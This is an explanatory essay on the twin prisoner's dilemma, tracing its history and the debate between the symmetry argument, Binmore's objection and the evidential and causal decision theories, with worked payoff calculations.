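# Cooperating with a perfect copy in the prisoner's dilemma

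## The prisoner's dilemma, Nash equilibrium and the set of options

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players must cooperate or defect without knowing what the other does. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round of this game against a copy that reasons exactly as she does. According to standard game theory, both should defect. But if the two players must choose alike, either both cooperate or both defect, and each prefers that both cooperate. Philosophers and game theorists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether this gives either player any reason to cooperate. Much of the disagreement is about which outcomes a player should compare when she asks whether she could do better.

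### The game and its origin

In the usual story, the police hold two suspects in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers both the same terms. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with the promise of early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a minor charge. Each suspect is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent. Silence counts as cooperation (with the other suspect, not with the police) and confession as defection.

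The game is slightly older than the story about prisoners. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, trace it to an experiment that the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran in January 1950 at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute. John Nash, a graduate student at Princeton, published his definition of equilibrium that same month, and Dresher and Flood wanted to show that it would not always predict behaviour well. Their two subjects played a hundred rounds for pennies. According to Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, equilibrium play would have earned the first player nothing and the second 50 cents, while steady cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, saw the payoffs on a blackboard at Rand and made up the story about prisoners for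 a talk to psychologists at Stanford. His unpublished notes, which Rasmusen (2000), in *Chapter Introductions for "Readings in Games and Information"*, dates to May 1950, are titled "A Two-Person Dilemma". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the present name first appeared in print in 1957.

Without the story, the game is a table of payoffs. The numbers below are a common choice, used, for example, in the online glossary entry *Prisoners' Dilemma*. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

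| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **She defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A symmetric two-move game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S, where T (temptation) is the payoff to a lone defector, R (reward) is the payoff to each player when both cooperate, P (punishment) is the payoff to each when both defect, and S (sucker) is the payoff to a lone cooperator.

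A second story from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fits the standard payoffs exactly. Bill has a blue cap and would rather have a red one, while Rose has a red cap and would rather have a blue one. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, both get 2 by swapping and 1 by keeping what they have. If only one gives, the giver is left with 0 and the other has both caps, worth 3.

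### Dominance, best response and Nash equilibrium

One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Defection yields 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector, so it strictly dominates cooperation. A player can work this out from her own payoffs, without any view about what the other player wants or will do.

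Few games have a dominant strategy. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects the other to go for the stag should join in, and one who expects the other to go for a hare should go for a hare too, so neither strategy dominates. A hunter's best response, the strategy with the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other, depends on what the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best response to either move is to defect.

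A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, described best responses as one set of strategies "countering" another, and defined an equilibrium as a set that counters itself. His longer paper, *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash 1951), has the wording that matters here: each player's strategy maximises her payoff "if the strategies of the others are held fixed". In Holt and Roth's practical version, nobody would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies simultaneously.

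The strategies in Nash's definition include mixed ones, in which a player leaves her action to chance with fixed probabilities. Let p be the probability that she cooperates and q the probability that the other does, with each using a private randomising device. Her expected payoff is the average of the four payoffs, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

U = pq·R + p(1 − q)·S + (1 − p)q·T + (1 − p)(1 − q)·P

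With the standard payoffs this becomes

U = 2pq + 0 + 3(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 2q.

The terms in pq cancel, which leaves a very simple game. A player starts with 1. Her own cooperation costs her 1, and the other's cooperation gives her 2. By symmetry, the other's payoff is 1 − q + 2p, so her cooperation gives the other 2. (The cancellation depends on T + S being equal to R + P, as it is in the exchange of caps. Other prisoner's dilemmas keep a term in pq.)

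No pair of strategies in which p is above zero is an equilibrium, because she would gain exactly p by lowering p to zero while q stayed the same. The same argument rules out any q above zero. That leaves only p = q = 0, where either player would lower their own payoff by moving towards cooperation. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even when mixed strategies are allowed. In the general case, the result follows from dominance, since, as Nash observed, no equilibrium can involve a dominated strategy.

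### Best among which options?

Whether a strategy is optimal can depend on the alternatives it is compared with. If a player could choose any of the four outcomes, she would choose the one in which she defects and the other player cooperates, which gives her a payoff of 3. She is not assumed to have that choice, because every outcome also depends on the other player's move. If the two players could sign an enforceable agreement, they could move together from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and both would gain. Such joint changes are part of the theory of coalitions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Nash excluded them by assuming that each player acts independently, without collaboration or communication.

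A player's option set is the set of outcomes she treats as open to her when she asks whether she could do better. In Nash's theory, it contains only the outcomes of unilateral deviations, in which she changes her own strategy while every other player's strategy stays fixed. Most textbook definitions take "could do better" to mean "could do better alone" without commenting on the restriction.

With the option set as an explicit ingredient, the test for equilibrium takes a general form. Call a list of strategies, one per player, a profile. A profile s passes for player i if nothing in her option set at s pays her more, or in symbols

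uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(s′) for every s′ in Oᵢ(s),

where uᵢ is her payoff and Oᵢ(s) her option set. An equilibrium is a profile that passes for every player. If Oᵢ(s) holds the profiles that differ from s in player i's strategy at most, the equilibria are Nash's.

In the twin case, the other player is an exact copy who will do whatever she does, so she might instead compare only the outcomes in which they act alike. In a symmetric game, the outcomes in which both players use the same strategy are called the diagonal because they run from corner to corner of the payoff table. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), a study of cooperation between language models, defines an equilibrium concept that has both tests as its extremes. At one extreme, a player considering a change expects the others to keep their strategies, and the symmetric equilibria are the symmetric Nash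 equilibria. At the other, she expects every other player to make the same change, so a shared strategy is an equilibrium only if no other shared strategy would give her a higher payoff.

Applied to the two outcomes that copies can reach, the tests give opposite results:

| Outcome under test | Option set | Payoff now | Payoff of the alternative | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | Copy's move fixed | 1 | 0, if she alone cooperates | Yes |
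| Both defect | Diagonal | 1 | 2, if both cooperate | No |
| Both cooperate | Copy's move fixed | 2 | 3, if she alone defects | No |
| Both cooperate | Diagonal | 2 | 1, if both defect | Yes |

If the copy's move is fixed, defecting gives her 1 more than cooperating, whichever move the copy makes. On the diagonal, where both make the same move, cooperating gives her 2 and defecting gives her 1. The same contrast holds for mixed strategies, where her payoff is U = 1 − p + 2q. If q is fixed, raising p from 0 to 1 lowers her payoff by 1. If q always equals p, the formula becomes U = 1 + p, which is highest when both cooperate for certain. The payoffs and the players' preferences and knowledge are the same in both calculations, which differ only in the set of options.

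Both tests are compatible with copies behaving alike. Nash proved that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium, and in the prisoner's dilemma that equilibrium, mutual defection, lies on the diagonal. A theorist who uses the Nash test can therefore agree that two copies will do the same thing. The tests differ on which alternatives a player should compare with that outcome. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause, disagrees on this with evidential decision theory, which judges an act by the outcomes to be expected given that one performs it.

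The diagonal test does not favour full cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. If T rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, two copies that share a probability p of cooperating but randomise independently each expect 1 + 3p − 2p². This is 2 at p = 1 but 2.125 at p = 3/4, because the copies sometimes choose differently, and the resulting payoffs of 5 and 0 average more than the 2 each gets from mutual cooperation. Full cooperation is the best shared strategy only when R is at least the average of T and S, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes some authors include in the definition of the game. The standard payoffs meet this condition, since R is 2 and the average of T and S is 1.5.

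### What makes a copy perfect

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes a new theory of rational choice, describes a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her twin. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. They know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. They decide in separate rooms without communicating, and neither decision has a causal influence on the other.

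Identical reasoning does not by itself guarantee that twins will choose alike. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) bases its argument that twins must match on two premises, that they use the same decision algorithm and that they apply it to the same problem. The second premise fails if their information differs. A copy who has overheard something about the other's plans may well reach a different conclusion. The premise also fails if their positions differ. In Dresher and Flood's experiment, mutual cooperation paid one player half a penny per round and the other a whole penny, so one person duplicated into both seats would have faced two different decisions. The argument therefore requires a symmetric game in which neither player has a special role.

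The copies must also be unable to communicate. A message from one copy could change what the other does, and cooperation might then be worthwhile because of its effects. The twin case is meant to exclude such effects, so that any remaining link between the two choices comes from their common origin.

A perfect copy is a player who reasons the same way as the original, has the same information, is in a symmetric position and cannot communicate with her. The original must also know that she faces a copy, because her option set consists of the outcomes she treats as open to her. If she thought her copy was a stranger, she would have no reason to exclude the outcomes in which they choose differently.

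No human has ever played against a perfect copy of themselves. Such copies are more plausible for software, but the requirements are still strict. Kundu and colleagues point out that, to match exactly, two agents built on a language model would need the same underlying model, the same quantization (the numerical precision at which the model's parameters are stored), the same surrounding software and the same instructions. They consider such matches rare in practice. If the agents also choose partly at random, even an exact match gives them only the same probabilities, so their moves can still differ.

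### Repeated play and altruism

People do cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas, and game theory has well-known explanations that don't involve copies. One is that the players will meet again. Nash raised this about the first experiment, in comments that Roth reproduces. He objected that a hundred rounds amount to "one large multimove game", in which a strategy includes reactions to what the other player has done. He described a pair of strategies in which each player cooperates until the other defects, and defects ever after. In a game with no known last round, this pair can be an equilibrium in the ordinary sense. With the standard payoffs, a player who keeps to the strategy earns 2 in every round, and one who departs from it earns 3 once and 1 in each later round. If the chance of another round is always at least one half, departing from it brings no gain. This comparison still changes one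 player's strategy while holding the other's fixed. Cooperation is worthwhile because defecting now provokes defection later, so the explanation doesn't apply to a single round.

Altruism works by changing the payoffs. Suppose a player adds the other's payoff, weighted by a, to her own. She then maximises (1 − p + 2q) + a(1 − q + 2p), which changes by 2a − 1 for each unit increase in p. If a is greater than one half, cooperation dominates, and she cooperates with copies and strangers alike. She is then no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoffs in the table should already include everything she cares about. In the twin case, each copy may be entirely selfish and cooperate because she wants 2 for herself rather than 1, with the other copy's equal gain playing no part in her reasons.

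## The symmetry argument and the objection to it, from the 1960s to the 1990s

The symmetry argument says that a selfish player should cooperate with someone who will choose as she does. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician and game theorist, made it about rational strangers, before it was applied to copies, in his 1966 book *Two-Person Game Theory*. Game theory already assumed that both players are rational and know this about each other. Rapoport argued that they will therefore act alike in a symmetric game, and that players who will act alike should both cooperate. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (Sasidevan and Sinha, 2015) describes this as possibly the earliest statement that cooperation is rational in the prisoner's dilemma.

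### From shared rationality to cooperation

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, restates the reasoning with the standard payoffs. From one player's side it goes like this:

1. Both players are completely rational, and each knows that the other is.
2. The game is symmetric, so the other player faces the same problem as she does.
3. Two rational people with the same problem reach the same answer, just as two good students do with the same sum.
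4. So whatever she decides, the other will decide too, and the outcome will lie on the diagonal.
5. On the diagonal, she gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.
6. So she should cooperate.

The usual case for defection also has the players reason in parallel. In a later essay, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rapoport himself has each prisoner follow the dominance argument and confess. Parallel reasoning alone therefore can't settle which answer the players will reach. The symmetry argument differs by moving from "they will reach the same answer" to "whatever one player decides, the other will decide too". Only the second claim lets a player count on the other to cooperate if she cooperates and to defect if she defects.

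The argument also assumes that reason recommends exactly one action. If it permitted either, two perfectly rational players could choose differently.

Rapoport did not press the point. According to Howard, he later favoured another solution, the "metagames" of Nigel Howard, in which players choose rules for responding to each other's strategies. Rapoport's later essay recommends trust instead. The prisoners escape the dilemma if each would keep an agreement not to confess and believes the other would too. Belief alone is not enough, because a player who is sure that the other will cooperate can still get 3 rather than 2 by defecting. Rapoport therefore asks for trustworthiness as well as trust, while the symmetry argument is supposed to work for players who have neither.

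The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended the argument more fully, first in "Prisoners, Paradox, and Rationality" (1977) and then in "Is the Symmetry Argument Valid?" (1985). Reiner (1995), in "Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma", summarises Davis's aim as showing that, under certain conditions, rationality prescribes cooperation in a single round. This claim is much stronger than the undisputed one that both players would be better off if both cooperated.

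Reiner's title points to an important condition for the symmetry argument, common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The dominance argument for defection doesn't require this, but in the symmetry argument a player has to know that the other is rational and that he thinks the same of her. If he suspects that she is irrational, he faces a different problem from hers, and she can't infer his answer from her own. Philosophers were still working on arguments of this type in 1997, when Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green published a paper on symmetry arguments for cooperation.

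### Hofstadter's superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter arrived at the same argument independently and tried it out on his friends. He described the result in his June 1983 *Scientific American* column, which he reprinted with a postscript in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985).

Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to telephone him with a single letter, C or D, which would be that person's move against each of the other nineteen. For each pair, the magazine would pay both players $3 if they both cooperated and $1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would receive $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected, while a single defector among nineteen cooperators would receive $95. Hofstadter told his friends to think only of their own winnings, not of beating the others, and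 to consult nobody.

Fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15 each. Whatever the others chose, a player would earn more by defecting. If k of the other nineteen cooperate, a defector earns 19 + 4k dollars and a cooperator earns 3k, so defecting earns at least $19 more.

Most of the defectors whose reasons Hofstadter reports had seen this. David Policansky compared the choice to a pair of buttons, one of which always pays more. Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown how well cooperative strategies do in repeated play, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Martin Gardner, who called it a "horrible dilemma", defected with regret. Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate and could not justify it. He described Nash's option set in everyday language when he said that what he did wasn't going to affect what anybody else did,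 so he might as well treat everything else as fixed.

The cooperators did not offer the symmetry argument either. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it, and Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Hofstadter, who had expected a majority to cooperate, thought these were the wrong reasons.

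The reasoning Hofstadter had hoped for starts from arithmetic. Two children in different counties who divide 507 by 13 both get 39, though neither influences the other. He argued that if reason alone determines the right move in the dilemma, it must determine the same move for everyone. A rational player then only has to compare what she gets if everyone cooperates, $57, with what she gets if everyone defects, $19.

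This argument holds even if the others have already moved. Hofstadter imagined their answers in sealed envelopes. A pupil who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 changes her mind about what the other envelopes contain, without supposing that their contents have changed. A player who switches from D to C should likewise revise her opinion of what the others have written.

Hofstadter called players who reason like this superrational. Each must be rational, rely on the others to be rational, rely on the others to rely on this, and so on. He didn't think this regress was a practical difficulty, because each player can end it by noticing that whatever choice is rationally required of one player is required of all.

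Superrational players need not all perform the same action. Hofstadter also considered an offer of a billion dollars to whichever of twenty people sends in their name, on condition that exactly one of them does. Nobody wins if they all do the same thing. The best shared strategy is for each to send their name with probability 1/20, which gives each a chance of winning of just under 2%. Sasidevan and Sinha say that players in Hofstadter's approach always choose the same action, whereas their own "co-action equilibrium" allows mixed strategies. That is true of his solution to the prisoner's dilemma but not of superrationality in general. He tested mixed strategies in the dilemma too, and found that two players who each cooperate with probability p expect 1 + 3p − p² dollars each, which is highest when p is 1.

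If superrationality is only an ideal, the trial counts very little against Hofstadter, since his friends plainly weren't following it. He later wished that his letter had stressed their rationality more. But the trial does suggest that one intelligent person's choice in this game is poor evidence of another's. If a player thinks that each of the others will match her with the same probability m, whether she cooperates or defects, she expects 3m dollars per opponent from cooperating and m + 5(1 − m) from defecting. Cooperation then looks better only if m is above 5/7, or about 71%. Among the twenty friends, 56% of all possible pairs had made the same choice.

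The comparison with arithmetic also has a weakness. A schoolgirl who would win a prize if 507 divided by 13 were 49 is not entitled to conclude that it is 49. Yet Hofstadter's player concludes that cooperation is rational because she would earn more if it were rational than if defection were. Hofstadter could fairly answer that payoffs are irrelevant to division but central to rational choice. But then the comparison with arithmetic shows at most that rational players will make the same choice, not which choice they will make.

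The reasoning here is also circular, because the player uses a conclusion about what reason will lead her to do in order to decide what to do. Hofstadter thought this circularity was harmless. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, is stricter about such reasoning in general. He proposes a principle of acyclicity, which blocks paradoxical self-reference in an agent's reasoning about her own rational choice, and discusses the prisoner's dilemma in light of it.

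Hofstadter's claim that defecting undermines one's reasons for defecting is only half right. A defector who hopes to exploit cooperators will be disappointed if everyone thinks as she does. But she also had another reason to defect, since a cooperator who meets a defector gets nothing, and that reason still holds when everyone defects.

Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented a game that helps show what is special about the prisoner's dilemma. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Wolf said he would push. This amazed Hofstadter, though he could see how a slight doubt about the others might grow once each player realised that the others must be having it too. In Wolf's game, confidence that everyone else will refrain is reason enough to refrain,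 because that is then the best response. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still does better by defecting, so she needs some link between the other's choice and her own to have a reason to cooperate.

### Binmore's fallacy of the twins

Ken Binmore, a British game theorist, denies that there is such a link. He set out his case at length in the 1990s and gives a short version in *Game Theory* (Binmore 2007), under the heading "Fallacy of the twins". He argues that the players in a prisoner's dilemma choose independently, and that the symmetry argument wrongly assumes that whatever one player chooses, the other will choose too. In his view, one of the two choices is irrational, so a rational player would not make it even if the other player did.

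Binmore can thus accept that rational players will make the same choice, while holding that either could still choose differently from the other. Elsewhere in the book, he imagines an authoritative guide to how rational players should play every game. If the guide recommended cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, each reader would expect the other to cooperate and would therefore defect.

He allows that the twins' reasoning would be correct in one setting, where the players are genetically identical and the question is which inherited behaviour best promotes biological fitness. It would then make sense to compare only the outcomes in which both behave alike, but this would be a game with one player. According to Sasidevan and Sinha, the standard reply to Rapoport and Hofstadter is that they allow only outcomes in which both players make the same choice, and so turn two individual decisions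 into a collective one.

Binmore also rejects the argument when the match is only probable. With the standard payoffs, a player would expect more from cooperating if she thought the other player would match her with a probability above three quarters, whichever move she made. He answers that if the choices are correlated at all, the players aren't choosing independently, so they aren't playing the prisoner's dilemma. He distinguishes this from a case in which only the players' information is correlated. They would still defect in that case, because defection is better whatever they learn.

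Binmore applies the same reasoning to elections. People sometimes say that a voter should count the votes of everyone who thinks as she does, perhaps 10,000 people, because they will vote if she votes. Binmore replies that there may well be many such people, but their decisions won't change if she stays at home.

Binmore's argument depends on his view that the numbers in the payoff table record what a player would choose if she knew the other player's move. The table therefore implies that she would defect whichever move she learned he had made, and Binmore concludes that she doesn't need to know his move to know her own.

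The last step does not follow if the choices are linked. A player could agree that she would defect if she learned the other player's move, whichever it was, and still want to cooperate before learning it, because she expects him to make the same choice she does. To rule this out, Binmore has to assume that her choice should not affect what she expects him to do. He calls this assumption independence, and it is the one the other side disputes.

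### Will, must and "whatever I do"

To compare the two sides, it helps to separate three claims: that the players will choose alike, that they must choose alike, and that each may treat the other's choice as varying with her own.

The prediction that the players will choose alike is also true if both defect. Scott Buresh, one of Hofstadter's friends, accepted something close to this prediction. He assumed that the others were going through the same mental process as he was, and because he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, he predicted six or seven cooperators, which was an excellent forecast. He then treated that number as fixed, calculated what he would earn by cooperating and by defecting, and defected. Hofstadter complained that Buresh had not applied the assumption to this final calculation, which the others could also make. But even if Buresh had done so and predicted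 that everyone would defect, he would still have had the same reason to defect.

The claim that the players must choose alike is stronger, since it rules out a mismatch altogether. For rational strangers, it holds only if reason recommends a single action and both players follow reason. Binmore can accept this, because it leaves open what one player would do if the other failed to follow reason. A player has to consider that case when she asks what would happen if she chose the other action.

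The symmetry argument requires that each player may assume the other will make the same choice as she does, whichever she is considering. Only then are her options reduced to mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Binmore's case depends on denying that she may assume this.

Even if two things always go together, that may not settle whether to do one for the sake of the other. Howard cites the philosopher A. J. Ayer's example of a Calvinist who abstains from sin in order to have been saved. Suppose that God decided long ago who is saved, and that sinlessness and salvation always go together. One can accept this and still think that abstaining is no way to obtain salvation, or one can think, as the Calvinist does, that it would be foolish to sin.

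### Copies and rational strangers

Part of Binmore's objection is that a rational player would not follow another player into an irrational choice. This applies to rational strangers but not to a literal copy. Two strangers match because both get the right answer, so they stop matching if one makes a mistake. Hofstadter overlooked this when he had his schoolgirl reason that if she gets 49, the boy in the other county will also write 49. If 49 is a mistake, he will probably write 39. But a copy that carries out the same calculation in the same way makes the same mistake, so it matches the original whether or not the original is rational.

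If the other player is a copy, the symmetry argument also no longer needs to assume that reason recommends only one action. In a game from Binmore's book, two drivers approach each other and each must keep to the left or to the right. Both sides are equally good as long as the drivers agree. Two rational strangers without a convention might well crash, since neither side is the rational one. Two exact copies that don't randomise will pick corresponding sides, because the same arbitrary feature settles the choice in both. An agent who knows that she faces a copy also doesn't need the long chain of assumptions about what each player knows of the other's rationality, because it is enough that the two work in the same way.

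The closer the match, the more natural it is to object that there is only one player. Howard answers this well by imagining two computer programs that differ in almost every respect, and even keep different records of past games, but use the same subroutine to decide what to do in a prisoner's dilemma. They are as separate as human twins, yet they always make the same choice in this game. Their interests are also separate, so their payoffs are not added together. Howard contrasts them with relatives who share genes. For a shared gene, the two relatives' payoffs do add up, so mutual cooperation is worth 4, a mismatch 3 and mutual defection 2. Cooperation is then the dominant strategy and there is no dilemma.

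Binmore could still insist that copies do not choose independently. They do in Nash's sense, since they neither collaborate nor communicate. If independence also requires that their choices be uncorrelated, they don't, and by Binmore's definition they aren't playing the prisoner's dilemma. But this is a decision about what to call the game, and the agent still has to choose between the same two moves with the same four payoffs.

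The more serious difficulty, which kept Sidney Nagel awake, is that a player's choice doesn't affect her copy in another room, even if the copy is certain to make the same choice. Philosophers were already arguing about such cases as Newcomb's problem, in which someone chooses between boxes that a reliable predictor of her choice has already filled. Anyone who thinks a player should treat whatever she can't influence as fixed will treat the copy's move as fixed too, however exact the copy is.

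## Whether a choice that causes nothing in the copy can count in favour of cooperating

Newcomb's problem raises the same difficulty. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed that she would take only that box. The player knows all this, but not what the predictor guessed.

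The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts his argument that two ways of reasoning about it both seem valid. One is that the player should take only the opaque box, because people who do so nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both boxes nearly always find the opaque one empty. The other is that she should take both, because the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. In a 2009 survey of philosophers cited in Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), 31% favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured taking one. According to a reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay, most of the rest were undecided or did not know the problem well enough.

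### Lewis's argument that the two problems are one

Nozick had already noticed the connection between Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, and his paper includes a dilemma between twins. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that the dilemma has the payoffs of a "symmetricized" Newcomb's problem. He argued that if both players are predictable, as the chooser is in Newcomb's problem, they have a way out in which one counts as the leader and the other as the follower.

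David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, went further and argued that the dilemma simply is a pair of Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner can take $1,000 for himself. If he leaves it, his partner gets $1,000,000. Three statements describe his position:

1. He can take or leave a thousand dollars.
2. He may also get a million, but nothing he does now affects whether he gets it.
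3. He gets the million if and only if his partner leaves her thousand.

The first two statements are also true in Newcomb's problem. The third becomes "he gets the million if and only if the predictor predicts that he will leave his thousand". Lewis argues in small steps that this difference doesn't matter. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, if the million depends on some process whose result could serve as one. One good process would be to build a replica of the player, put it in the same situation and see what it does. The most readily available replica of a prisoner, though perhaps a poor one, is his partner, who is in the same situation.

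The standard payoffs fit this description exactly. A player gets 1 by defecting, and another 2 if and only if the other player cooperates. She therefore faces a Newcomb problem with 1 in the transparent box and 2 in the opaque one.

Lewis concluded that anyone who would take one box because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner. He would do neither himself, and he thought a prisoner should defect and take the thousand however similar the two prisoners are and however certain they are that they will make the same choice.

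Some philosophers think Lewis claimed too much. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, holds that only some prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems. José Luis Bermúdez objects that a player in the dilemma by definition knows nothing about the other's choice, whereas Newcomb's player has good evidence about the prediction. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, replies that this dispute is about terminology and doesn't settle what two such people should do.

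Another reservation, from Neal, is that Newcomb's predictor makes a prediction about one particular player, but the choice of a partner from the same population is no better evidence about her than about anyone else in it. This distinguishes a predictor from a similar stranger, but not from a copy, whose choice is evidence about one agent in particular. Lewis's argument therefore fits the twin prisoner's dilemma better than the ordinary one.

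### The two calculations

Evidential and causal decision theory both tell a player to maximise her expected payoff, and they disagree about which probabilities to use. Let a be her move and u(a, C) and u(a, D) her payoffs from it if the other player cooperates or defects. The two expected payoffs are

EDT: V(a) = P(C | a)·u(a, C) + P(D | a)·u(a, D)

CDT: U(a) = P(C)·u(a, C) + P(D)·u(a, D)

In the first line, P(C | a) is the probability that the other cooperates given that she does a, and it can differ from one of her moves to the other. In the second line, P(C) is her overall probability that the other cooperates, and she uses the same number for both of her moves because neither has any effect on his. (In problems other than two-player games, the other's move gives way to whatever else matters and lies outside her influence.)

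Suppose she thinks that the other will match her move with probability r, whichever move she makes. With the standard payoffs, EDT gives

V(cooperate) = 2r + 0·(1 − r) = 2r

V(defect) = 1·r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r

Cooperating is better if r is above 3/4. In any prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is better if r is above (T − S) / (T − S + R − P).

For CDT, let q be her overall probability that the other cooperates. Then

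U(cooperate) = 2q

U(defect) = 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

Defecting is better by exactly 1, whatever q is. The matching probability r does not appear in the calculation, so an agent who follows CDT defects against a perfect copy just as she does against a stranger.

The degree of entanglement, δ, is easy to confuse with r, but it measures how much she expects the other's probability of cooperating to change per unit change in her own. Switching from certain defection to certain cooperation raises her probability from 0 to 1. If the other matches her with probability r in both cases, his probability of cooperating rises from 1 − r to r, so δ = 2r − 1. EDT's threshold of 3/4 for r is therefore a threshold of 1/2 for δ.

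| Matching probability r | Entanglement δ | EDT value of cooperating | EDT value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A matching probability of one half means no entanglement, because a partner who tosses a coin matches the player's move half the time even though his move has nothing to do with hers.

The conversion needs more care if the two matching probabilities differ. Neal considers a partner who matches cooperation with probability 0.2 and defection with probability 0.9. The partner's chance of cooperating is then 0.2 if the player cooperates and 0.1 if she defects, so δ is only 0.1. With the standard payoffs, the EDT value of cooperating minus that of defecting is 2δ − 1, so EDT favours defecting here. Lewis averages unequal probabilities. In his version, EDT favours leaving the thousand if the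 average is above (1 + c)/2, where c is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. That threshold is 0.5005 if value is proportional to money. With the standard payoffs, c is 1/2, so the threshold is again 3/4.

Neal also calculates how much one's own choice could reveal about a stranger's. Suppose a player's knowledge of people like herself is equivalent to having watched n of them, half of whom cooperated. Her own choice is one more observation, and the entanglement is 1/(n + 1). With a thousand and a million at stake, EDT recommends cooperating as long as n is below about 1,000. With the standard payoffs, it recommends cooperating only if n is less than one. EDT therefore gives little general support to cooperating with strangers when the gains are modest. An exact copy is different because the evidence comes from how the two agents work, so no number of observations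 of other people would weaken it.

### Good news and good effects

Lewis defends defecting with the dominance argument and makes its causal basis explicit. He argues that nothing the player does affects her copy's move, and that defecting gets her 1 more whatever that move is, so she should defect.

Carlsmith rejects CDT but presents its case fairly, using an example from Gary Drescher in which a friend can see inside Newcomb's opaque box. Whatever the friend sees, if you ask which choice will leave you richer, the friend will honestly answer that taking both boxes will. A friend who could see the copy's move would likewise always advise defection, and it seems odd to reject advice that you know a better-informed friend would give. A defender of EDT can answer that this is good advice for someone who has learned the copy's move. The player hasn't learned it, and until she chooses, her evidence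 about it depends on what she is going to do.

Causal theorists reply that evidence of this sort is no reason to act. In their standard example, the smoking lesion, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer. Smoking is then bad news about a person's health, but it doesn't cause the cancer. Someone who enjoys smoking and gives it up to avoid the bad news loses the pleasure and is no safer. Lewis called such behaviour "managing the news". On this view, cooperating with a copy is the same mistake. The copies' common origin corresponds to the lesion, and a player who cooperates lowers her payoff by 1 to receive good news about a move that she can't affect.

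Defenders of EDT answer the lesion case with the tickle defence. The smoker's craving is already evidence that she has the lesion, and lighting a cigarette adds no more, so EDT permits her to smoke. If the defence also worked for copies, EDT would recommend defecting, because a player who noticed her own inclinations would already know what her copy was likely to do. Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes at length, argues that it need not work for copies. The two players may share the process of deliberation itself, and no inclination that a player notices along the way shows for certain how that process will end, so she finds out only by deciding.

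Cooperating copies also end up with 2 each, and defecting copies with 1. People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem face a similar taunt, which Lewis used as the title of *Why Ain'cha Rich?* He replies that they never had the option of taking the million. Likewise, a defector whose copy defects could have had 0 or 1 and took 1, while a cooperator whose copy cooperates could have had 2 or 3 and took 2. On Lewis's view, the defector made the better choice and got less only because its options were worse.

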